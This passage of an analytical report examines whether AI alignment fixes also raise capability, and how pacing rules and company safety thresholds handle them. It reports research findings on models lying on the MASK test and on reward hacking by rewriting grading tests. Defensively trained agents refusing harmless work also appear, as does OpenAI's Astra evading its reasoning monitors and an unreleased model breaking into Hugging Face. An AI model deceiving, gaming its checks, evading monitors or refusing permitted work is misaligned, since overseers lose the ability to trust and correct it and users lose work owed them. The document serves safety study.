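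Comparing models from the same developer reduces confounding, because those models are likely to share more of their training. Among the Mistral models that Petrova and Burden tested, Mistral Large 3 scored 2.92 out of 5 for alignment, slightly below Mistral Small 3.2 at 3.05. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison more systematically. Across all developers, more capable models were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (the correlation between capability and avoiding such acts was −0.44). Within individual developers' ranges, the correlation varied in sign and averaged −0.14. For resisting jailbreaks, the within-developer correlation with capability averaged 0.26. These averages are rough because most developers supplied only a few models, but they give little support to the idea that capability by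 itself drives either behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also show how much the results depend on the choice of models and scoring formula. In R-Judge, one of the four agent-safety benchmarks they examined, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides which are unsafe. The correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when they averaged the model's success on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they scored the same answers only by how many safe records it correctly passed. The second correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. They had also seen an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and a test of harmful agent tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02).

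### Honesty apart from accuracy

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built the kind of test that *Safetywashing* had called for. They separated honesty from accuracy, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed. To find out what a model believes, they ask it a factual question in neutral terms, several times and in several ways. They also put it in a situation that encourages it to contradict that belief, for example by giving it private facts and instructions that favour a false story. A model is accurate if its belief is true, and it lies if its statement contradicts its belief, even if that belief is wrong.

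The full set has 1,500 examples. Grok 2 lied on 63% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Telling small models to be honest, or adjusting their internal representations, raised honesty by roughly 7 to 13 percentage points, so developers could improve it without training a larger model.

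The negative correlation may partly reflect the scoring. A model's honesty score on MASK is the share of examples on which it doesn't lie. Evasive answers count as not lying, and a model can't lie on a question where it has no consistent belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues report that larger models hold more consistent beliefs. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 50 questions out of 100 and a large model on 90, and each lies on 40% of the questions where it has a belief. The small model tells 20 lies and scores 80%, while the large one tells 36 and scores 64%, although they are equally inclined to lie.

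The correlation changed sign in *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum analysis of later models on the public MASK leaderboard. Honesty had a correlation of 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles), 0.47 with LiveBench (a mixture of tasks) and 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), though the last was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The analysis measured capability by test results, whereas the MASK paper used training compute, so newer models may not be the only reason for the change.

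Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard shows that capability doesn't fully explain honesty scores. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 79%, its later Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72%, and Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning, 95%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 56%, and *Smarter Models Lie Less* identifies it as lying unusually often for its capability. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* found a similar split among seven newer systems. Most stayed on or below the original downward trend, but two were much more honest than that trend implied and were among the most accurate. Different developers can evidently reach similar capability with very different levels of honesty.

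The trend on TruthfulQA also reversed, with larger models at first doing worse because they repeated more misconceptions and still larger ones then doing better. *Safetywashing* says the same might happen with sycophancy. Its table describes the chat models of 2024 and may therefore not show which problems will remain in later ones.

### Choosing indicators and judging projects

A regulator could still use these methods to choose indicators. Suppose a gating rule lets a developer train a larger model once its current one reaches 80% on TruthfulQA. The developer could pass by making the current model more capable in any way the rule permits, so the rule would encourage the progress it is meant to slow. An honesty test like MASK would be harder to pass that way, as long as regulators repeat the correlation check on each new generation of models. Regulators should also choose the comparison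 models themselves, because a developer who chose them could make almost any benchmark look independent of capability. In the invented example, giving one model a safety fix lowered the correlation from 0.9 to 0.6.

A safety benchmark with a strong negative correlation with capability can still be useful. For example, a biology test on which more capable models look more dangerous is a poor measure of alignment progress, but it could help a regulator decide when a model has crossed a capability threshold and needs safeguards.

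A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark a good indicator of safety. On R-Judge's official scoring, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and, according to Wang and colleagues' summary, found recurring gaps between the behaviour researchers measured and the risks they made claims about. Relying on one overall safety score is also risky. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined eight benchmarks across 134 models and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. A developer could do well on an average of such tests while neglecting one kind of safety.

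A regulator cannot use these correlations to determine whether a particular research project is safety work or capability work. A project to improve TruthfulQA results might teach a model more facts, or it might stop the model repeating myths that it can already identify as false. The benchmark's correlation is 0.81 in both cases. A project on jailbreaks, where the correlation is low, could still produce a faster training method that every developer adopts.

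To judge a project, a regulator would need to compare the same model with and without the fix. Ren and colleagues considered making this comparison a norm for researchers but thought that too weak, because people ignore such norms once a benchmark becomes popular and a larger model is the easiest way to do well on it. Their objection is to voluntary norms, but a regulator could make the comparison compulsory.

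## 2024 to 2026: what individual fixes did to capability

Comparing one model with and without a fix directly measures the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time that a developer loses by making a system aligned. If a model scores 70 on a capability test without the fix and 67 with it, the tax is three points. If it scores 73 with the fix, the tax is minus three points and the fix is coupled.

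Several teams published comparisons of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Nearly all used small models, which are cheap to retrain, and the results range from agents that can hardly start their work to a tenfold rise in solved problems. Much of that range comes from differences in the baseline each team chose.

### Fixes that cost some capability

The text that language models are first trained on includes a lot about AI, such as fiction about murderous computers and research on how AI systems might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects how models behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). For one model, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the aligned option. They then gave each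 model thousands of scenarios and recorded which of two actions it chose for an AI assistant.

The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the extra documents. On scenarios the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the second model hadn't just memorised answers. The gap remained after chat training, with rates of 34% and 9% when the prompt asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour.

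Across seven capability tests, the average score fell from 49% to 45%. Scores for following instructions stayed at 62%, while scores on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%. A version that added the documents only in the last 1% of base training lost about two points on average and kept most of the alignment gain.

Even this small loss of capability is uncertain. The designers of the original training text had tuned it to do well on several of these tests, so adding almost any other text might have lowered the scores. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat runs to measure how much identical ones differ. The true loss could be close to zero, but the results don't suggest a gain.

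In the broadest of these comparisons, AI agents invented the fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking, in open models with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked its safety score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method scored better than the untreated model on a safety test the agents had not seen.

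Instruction following fell under all ten fixes, although Anthropic announced that they came "without degrading capabilities". The drop was 9.5 to 12 points under the fixes for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations and hallucination. General knowledge held steady or rose under eight of the ten fixes, and school mathematics did under seven, but the fix for reward hacking lowered mathematics scores by ten points.

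These fixes still passed the team's capability check, because the check rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score was entirely below the interval for the untreated model. Suppose a model follows its instructions on 60% of 200 prompts before a fix and on 48% after it. The intervals, about 53% to 67% before and about 41% to 55% after, overlap, so the fix passes, even though chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time.

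Chance is also unlikely to explain why all ten fixes lowered the score. If each fix were equally likely to raise or lower it, all ten would lower it only 1 time in 1,024. The results aren't fully independent, because the fixes share only five starting models, and a lucky score for an untreated model would make every fix to it seem to lower the score. But even five falls out of five would happen only 1 time in 32. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

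The search itself may have caused part of the capability loss. An agent scored only on safety has no reason to preserve more capability than the cut-off requires. A stricter check might have led the agents to fixes that reduced capability less, or to fewer fixes. Experienced human researchers also submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures. For three of those seven, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero for safety.

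A pacing regulator would worry about fixes that raise capability, whereas the team worried about fixes that lower it, but the same check would be no better at detecting gains. With 200 prompts, many fixes could add ten points and still leave the intervals overlapping.

### Fixes with little effect on capability

Training data sometimes teaches a useful skill and a bad habit together. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a simple way to teach mostly the skill. They add an instruction to each training prompt, asking the model to show the bad habit, such as writing code that passes the visible test and fails on everything else. The model can then produce the bad examples by following instructions, so training puts less pressure on it to adopt the habit in general. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

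They tried this in four settings, on models that included Google's Gemma with two billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion:

- **Coding.** They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on solutions that cheated. With inoculation, it cheated less and solved more problems than it did after ordinary training on the same data. Under two of the four prompts they tried, it even solved more than before any of this training, probably because it still learned code syntax and how to follow instructions.
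- **Mathematics.** Most of the prompts that told the model the user was right reduced sycophancy. They also slightly lowered accuracy on the kind of problem the model had trained on, and raised it on a different kind.
- **Restaurant reviews.** The data taught the model to rate any review that mentioned ambiance too highly. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that this false pattern had cost.
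- **Online arguments.** Four of the five prompts reduced harassment, and the replies became slightly more persuasive.

On clean data, the prompts did not significantly harm performance on the main task, but the model followed instructions less well after training on the online arguments. The method is also sensitive to wording. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if..." made it much less effective. Developers must also know in advance which habit to name.

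Anthropic researchers tested inoculation on a larger model in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), using the kind of training that the company uses for its products. Models that learned to hack their coding tasks could become misaligned in other ways, for example by deceiving people. Penalising detected hacks prevented this spread. Inoculation prompts did too, although the model kept hacking during training. These experiments are closer to commercial practice than those on a two-billion-parameter model, but the researchers didn't measure how the remedies affected the finished model's performance on its tasks. The results are therefore evidence that the remedies improve alignment, but they don't show whether the remedies carry an alignment tax.

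### When less hacking meant more solved problems

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) reports the clearest measured gain. Wu and Tang trained small models on programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site, and left a loophole that let a model rewrite the tests used to grade its code. A solution earned 0.5 points if it ran and another 3 if it passed every test.

The models tried to cheat from the start by writing replacement tests, but their own code couldn't pass them. They went back to trying to solve the problems honestly and mostly failed. After about 25 rounds of training, they learned to replace the tests with commands that merely printed something, and cheating became their usual approach.

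To counter this, Wu and Tang used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sentences gave them a "shortcut" direction. During training, they measured how far each attempt pointed in that direction and cut the reward for attempts above the average:

*r*′ = *r* × (1 − α / (1 + e^−*z*))

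where *r* is the original reward, *z* is the number of standard deviations above the average, and α sets the strength of the cut. Take a successful hack that earned 3.5 points and has *z* = 1. If α is 1, it still earns 0.94, which is more than honest code that runs but fails a test. If α is 2, it earns −1.62, so the model does better to fail honestly. That fits the results for Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with four billion parameters, whose hacking rate was 84% when α was 1 and 25% when it was 2.

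The table gives the results with α set to 2. Wu and Tang measured hacking with the loophole open and problem solving with it closed, so no model could raise its LeetCode or HumanEval score by rewriting tests. HumanEval is a separate set of programming problems.

| Model | Training | Hacking rate | LeetCode solved | HumanEval solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Loophole, no fix | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
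| Phi-4-mini | Loophole, with fix | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No loophole, no fix | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No loophole, with fix | 2.7% | 15.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Loophole, no fix | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Loophole, with fix | 15.1% | 5.1% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No loophole, no fix | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Loophole, no fix | 75.2% | 14.0% | 62.8% |
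| Qwen3-8B | Loophole, with fix | 16.0% | 24.5% | 67.1% |

The fix raised genuine success in every model that had trained with the loophole. Whether this counts as a capability gain depends on the baseline. With the fix, Phi-4-mini solved ten times as many LeetCode problems as the hacking model, but fewer than a model that never had the loophole. The fix recovered most of the performance lost to hacking, but made almost no difference when Wu and Tang applied it to training without a loophole.

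Part of the recovery may also come from a change in the model's behavior rather than its skill. The hacking version of Phi-4-mini solved almost no LeetCode problems but still solved 57% of HumanEval, so it had kept much of its skill and had perhaps stopped using it on the problems where it had learned to cheat. If capability means what a model can do, regardless of what it tends to do, the fix raised capability by less than the LeetCode scores suggest. This difference should matter to a regulator trying to measure progress, even though it won't matter to a customer who wants working code.

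Other experiments also show that hacking can fall while performance holds steady or improves. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, all four remedies brought hacking below 20%, but only penalising detected hacks and removing hacked examples before reinforcement learning preserved real performance. Both did better than inoculation prompting. The method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises changes in how the model processes the wording of the task, without constraining its answers. It kept hacking below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%, and true accuracy stayed the same or improved.

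One result suggests that a fix may do more than recover lost capability. In an environment much like Wu and Tang's, a Qwen3-4B model trained with penalties from a perfect hack detector solved more problems than one trained with no loophole at all. The advantage held across three training runs, but its cause is unclear, and less accurate detectors, the only kind available to developers of real products, made the model worse at coding.

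Capability can also affect hacking. When Wu and Tang gave Phi-4-mini easier problems, it kept earning rewards legitimately and never began hacking successfully. When they limited the number of correct answers that could count towards training, the models began hacking sooner. A developer could therefore reduce hacking by making a model better at its tasks, and a regulator would struggle to say whether that was alignment work.

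Results from commercial models are harder to attribute to any one fix, because companies tend to apply several at once. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi cleaned and audited its training environments and also added alignment data in the middle of training.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

In 2024 some alignment researchers argued that the field should look for fixes with a negative alignment tax, meaning fixes that also make models more capable, because companies would adopt them without being made to, even if they cared little about safety or worked in countries that don't regulate AI. Training on human feedback had already spread this way.

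One objection is that such a fix speeds up the race. This applies Conjecture's 2023 objection to a whole research strategy. If all the competitors adopt the fix, none gains an advantage, but they have less time to solve the remaining alignment problems.

As with training on human feedback, the strategy's value depends largely on what others would have done anyway. Companies that would profit from a fix will probably look for it themselves, so the strategy helps most where they have overlooked the fix or looked in the wrong place.

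A stronger claim is that alignment bottlenecks are capability bottlenecks. On this view, models fail at long tasks largely because they game the checks, lose track of what the user wanted or misreport their progress, so developers can't get much further without solving alignment problems. A model that rewrites its tests, for example, gets little practice at programming. The Qwen Team's argument that developers must keep rebuilding their checks fits this view well, and so do Wu and Tang's results.

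The claim holds less well for other failures. Tice and colleagues greatly reduced the share of scenarios in which a model chose actions such as deceiving its overseers, but their models did no better on capability tests. A willingness to resist shutdown needn't make a model worse at writing software, and if it appears in only one task in a million, it may never cost the developer a sale. Researchers who looked only for negative taxes would tend to neglect such failures, which are among those that most worry people who want to slow AI down.

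Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each experiment took about half an hour. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and fixes for those will be slow to test. The researchers worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. So removing an obstacle that holds back both may not help them equally.

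### Safety training that makes an agent less safe

The idea of an alignment tax assumes that a developer who gives up some capability gets at least some safety in return. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that training can make an agent both less capable and less safe. Their main evidence comes from their own earlier experiments on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

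In one attack, the hidden text is a request for the agent to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by removing a particular user. The original model refused. A defensively trained model rejected more than 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark but carried out attacks like this one 78% of the time. It had apparently learned to detect words common in attacks, and this request contained none of them.

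The same tendency made the agents bad at ordinary work. Defended models failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. The agents had not yet read any outside content at that step, so they were reacting to the task itself. One mistaken refusal could make a long task fail, because the software around the model kept retrying and the model kept refusing. The share of tasks that ran out of time rose from 13% to as much as 99%.

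Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make an agent's actions safe, because safety depends on what the user has authorised, which the model's input doesn't contain. They propose a separate check between the agent and its tools. If a user has granted access to one folder, the check blocks any action outside it. This applies the principle of least privilege from computer security. The check would also recover capability, since developers could drop the training that makes agents refuse harmless work.

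Their evidence is strong against the defences they tested but weaker against training in general. Developers can put some information about permissions into a prompt, though Li and Zhao report that one defence of this sort did worse in use than no defence. One of Chen and colleagues' fixes for prompt injection also beat the untreated model on a held-out test with an agent using tools. But that fix lowered instruction following by roughly ten points, and the capability tests included no long agent tasks, so the results don't show whether the repaired model could get past the first step of ordinary work.

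This matters for any pacing rule that treats the alignment tax as evidence of good faith, because a developer could give up a lot of performance and end up with a more dangerous agent.

### An obedient model in the wrong hands

Even a fully successful alignment fix can help someone do harm. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider future AI systems that surpass people at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system may seize power for its own ends if it is misaligned, or its operators may use it to seize power for themselves if it is aligned with them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques reduce the first risk and plausibly increase the second, because a malicious person can do little with a system that won't reliably pursue anyone's goals.

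The size of the second danger depends on who has what kind of access to the model. Anyone who can prompt it can try to get around its refusals. A customer who can retrain it through the developer's service can change how it usually behaves. The developer can give it different goals using the same techniques that aligned it, and so can anyone who steals its parameters or downloads them if they are published.

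As a hypothetical example of the trade-off, suppose people give a model 10,000 tasks, ten of them from malicious users, and the model does what its user wants 80% of the time. Each time it fails an honest user, it causes one unit of accidental harm. If a fix raises the success rate to 95%, accidents fall from 1,998 to about 500, and malicious successes rise from 8 to 9.5. The fix reduces total harm unless each malicious success causes more than about 1,000 units. It is clearly worth having if the malicious users want to send spam, but may not be if one of them wants a pathogen.

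A fix may make a model more willing to explain biology without adding to what it knows, so capability tests need not record a change. Similarly, in 2022 InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to, and Wichers and colleagues report that inoculation prompting sometimes made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. These are small effects in weak models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that the argument about catastrophe is speculative.

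They don't think the trade-off is unavoidable. Training for harmlessness counteracts it, and research on robustness, which makes a model's good behaviour harder to undo, could reduce misuse without making the model more obedient. Other safety goals can make misuse easier. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct and redirect them, but such a system may also accept correction from whoever takes control.

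### Which fixes look separable

The best candidates for improving alignment without raising capability are fixes that change a model's choices but not the skills it is trained on. Training on documents about well-behaved AI is one example, and the agents' fix for power seeking may be another. These fixes seem to change behaviour a lot while reducing capability only slightly, at least in models with a few billion parameters. A regulator could permit them with little fear of an immediate jump in capability if its tests were precise enough to detect one.

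Fixes for reward hacking in coding are much harder to separate from capability gains, because the model learns the job by practising honest work. Training a model to follow its user's wishes more closely is hard to separate for a similar reason, since following those wishes is most of what customers pay for. External permission checks leave the model unchanged, so they can't raise its score on any test, but they could lead a company to give its agents far more to do.

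All of these judgements concern the model that received the fix. Spillover into later models is almost never measured, and none of the experiments above measured it. The closest evidence is a trial in which Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If that works reliably, a company could spend less staff time on aligning each new model and perhaps release the next one sooner. The team has also published its code, and a system like this could probably search for training methods that raise scores other than safety scores. The trial did not test whether the method would speed up releases or raise other scores.

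A proper measurement would require training several successors with the fix and several without it. Three of each would take about 120,000 chip-hours if each run used as much compute as those of Tice and colleagues, whose models were far behind the frontier. Even that would measure only what the successors gained from reusing the method, not the revenue that the fix brought in or the research that the repaired model did.

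## 2023 to August 2026: company thresholds and draft treaties that halt development until it is safe

A developer can set a limit for its own models without knowing how much an alignment fix will make later models more capable. It names a capability threshold, tests each model against it, and promises to add safeguards or stop when a model reaches it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all made such promises between 2023 and 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a model might have reached the company's highest threshold, and it had to decide which work to stop.

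### From test to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could do severe harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

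1. OpenAI runs automated tests, and experts investigate further if the results call for it.
2. A group of senior staff compares the results with the thresholds.
3. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and the company's leaders make the final decision.
5. If OpenAI hasn't yet specified safeguards that would be good enough for a Critical model, it halts further development.

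OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Teaching the model to refuse therefore doesn't lower its score, but a fix that makes it better at finishing tasks can raise it. The benefit to alignment counts only at the fourth step, when the group assesses the safeguards. An update that brings unexpectedly large capability gains also has to go through the procedure. A coupled fix is fairly easy to handle before a halt, because OpenAI tests the fixed model and adds safeguards if it has crossed a threshold.

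### What the companies promised to stop

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI promised in 2025 to "halt further development" at the fifth step above. Meta promised the same year to stop developing a model if it reached Meta's critical risk threshold and the company couldn't mitigate the risk. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reprints a letter from Senator Bernie Sanders to the companies' leaders that quotes all three promises.

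OpenAI was still applying its 2025 thresholds when it released Astra in September 2026. In February of that year, Anthropic had dropped its promise to halt development until it was safe. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July, adds that a developer that pauses alone may lose its ability to do safety research.

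Anthropic now commits to delay development only in certain scenarios. In one, it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development as needed until it can. This is in effect a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

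The table compares the wording of these promises and, for OpenAI, the main text of the framework.

| Promise | What stops | Training to repair the model | A repair that raises capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Training of more powerful models | Allowed by implication | Not mentioned, but it would produce a more powerful model |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Further development" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
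| Meta, 2025 | Development, if Meta can't mitigate the risk | Implied before the stop, not mentioned after it | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Development and deployment, as needed | Not mentioned, but consistent with the purpose of the delay | Not mentioned |

Anthropic's old wording comes closest to saying how to treat a fix that also raises capability, but its answer is unhelpful. Read literally, it would permit a fix that leaves capability unchanged and forbid the hypothetical fix that raises a model's capability from 98 to 102.

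OpenAI's clause halts further development only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, which it can do on paper. A halt that lasted until the safeguards were built could produce a deadlock. One safeguard that OpenAI lists against a misaligned model is the model's own alignment, which developers usually improve by training, and OpenAI couldn't do that during the halt if "further development" includes all training. Requiring only a specification avoids the deadlock but weakens the halt, because a company that has prepared its specification in advance need not halt at all, though it would still need working safeguards to continue development.

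Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research depends partly on speed. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. If AI agents find a string of alignment fixes that also raise capability, those gains could help meet the threshold, whereas the same gains from newly hired researchers would not.

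### August 2026: OpenAI's Astra

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, another unreleased model not involved in the break-in, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

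OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave a fuller account. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much other Astra work were still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before the large run. Some Astra training also continued in secured environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into those environments first.

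OpenAI thus sorted its work mainly by security and scale. Alignment research got priority but still had to meet the security standard. Nobody had to decide whether a fix would also raise capability. For example, OpenAI could train a model to stop exploiting flaws in its rewards, whatever the effect on capability, as long as the training was done securely. This approach addresses the danger that a model might escape or attack something during training, but it doesn't limit how capable the model becomes.

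It is debatable whether this was the halt OpenAI had promised. Sanders thought it was time for a full pause. OpenAI doesn't discuss the halt clause in its August and September statements. But it announced the stricter controls with the news about Astra, so it could argue that it had already specified the safeguards. It had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

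OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Its evidence included these results:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never did.

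OpenAI released Astra two days later, with tighter access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. But Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and could sometimes evade them when testers told it to try. OpenAI therefore had to weigh better behaviour against weaker monitoring when it decided whether to release Astra, and it made that decision under a standard it had set itself.

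Astra was both more capable and better aligned than its predecessor. OpenAI attributes the better alignment to changes at several stages, including more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. Stricter grading also raised honest performance in Wu and Tang's small models. OpenAI's statements include no comparison of Astra with and without these changes, so they don't show how much capability the changes added.

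OpenAI held back its large run partly because it wanted more evidence of alignment first. Work that supplied this evidence helped the run go ahead, so it evidently also helped capability. Every gating rule is designed to work this way. A fix that adds nothing to the current model's capability can still bring the next model closer, because it helps the developer meet the condition for continuing.

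### A limit on speed

A fixed threshold limits how capable a model may become before its developer adds safeguards. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that companies also limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow. Forethought worries that AI will speed up AI research until nobody has time to check the results.

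The proposal concerns software progress, meaning improvement that doesn't come from more computing power. One measure is how quickly the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls. If that amount normally halves every year, tripling the pace means it halves every four months, an eightfold drop in a year. Forethought considers AI that can triple the pace very dangerous. To leave a margin, it proposes that companies pause when they make three years of normal progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause, unless they already have strong protections.

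One of these protections is a speed limit. The company works out how fast it can safely improve its overall capabilities with its current procedures, and promises not to go faster. It may break the promise if keeping it would mean falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, and it can adopt a new policy with a higher limit. These are large loopholes, though a company that used either would have to explain why.

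Forethought doesn't discuss coupled fixes, but a speed limit would treat them differently from a threshold. Suppose a company may halve its training requirements twice in a year, a reduction by a factor of four. It has already reduced them by a factor of three when it finds a fix for reward hacking that would reduce them by a further factor of 1.5. The total would be 4.5, which exceeds the limit, so the company would have to wait until about a month after the year ends to adopt the fix. A fixed threshold could block the same fix for as long as the company lacked the required safeguards. However, a speed limit would stop a company far below the threshold from making an enormous jump that the threshold would allow.

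A speed limit also covers some of the spillovers that a test of one model misses, because gains in later models appear in the company's overall progress even if nobody traces them back to the fix. It does not cover gains at other companies.

Like any limit on measured capability, a speed limit by itself doesn't account for better alignment. But Forethought's limit depends on how fast the company can advance *safely*, so a fix that makes models easier to control might justify a higher limit. Someone would then have to judge how much higher, and the company that wants to use the fix would have a conflict of interest.

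Forethought also proposes a commitment to use more than twice as much internal computing to run AI for alignment research as for capability research. It is least sure about this proposal and notes that the two kinds of work may be hard to separate, a problem that the speed limit avoids.

### Restraint and safety progress

The case for slowing down depends on how people use the time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes safety progress, a growing ability to develop new levels of capability safely, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. He also lists risk evaluation, the ability to tell how dangerous a step would be. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

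Carlsmith uses "red-lighting" for stopping progress and "green-lighting" for approving further steps once they are safe enough. A coupled fix improves safety, but it is also the kind of capability gain that red-lighting is meant to stop. Carlsmith accepts that there is a case for stopping alignment research as well, since someone might think it hopeless with current methods or fear that it will lead to capability breakthroughs. They might use the time to enhance human abilities first, or give up on advanced AI altogether.

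Carlsmith thinks a halt lasting decades would be hard to sustain. Governments can track large numbers of chips, but monitoring research into better algorithms will be harder, and each improvement makes any chips outside the regime more dangerous. Because a halt may end early, he thinks its main purpose should be to allow alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. He would prefer approvals at each new level of capability to a single long pause.

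Carlsmith also concedes that delay has a downside, because safe superintelligence might greatly reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk entirely, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. For someone focused on people alive today, who would also count the ordinary deaths that superintelligence might prevent, the required reduction is closer to one percentage point a year.

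By these figures, the treatment of coupled fixes could determine whether a halt is worthwhile. Suppose alignment research reduces the risk by one percentage point a year, ten times the 0.1-point loss from halting. If a ban on coupled fixes cut that reduction to 0.05 points a year, the halt would do more harm than good by this measure. Research would have to slow drastically for that to happen, but it might if most useful fixes are coupled. The calculation leaves out any danger from the capability that those fixes add.

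Carlsmith accepts several other tradeoffs. International restraint could concentrate power, let authoritarian states catch up, or provoke a backlash. Progress held back by a halt might build up and then arrive too quickly for society to adapt. Countries that jointly approve new models might have to share valuable algorithms to assess those models, which could spread capability.

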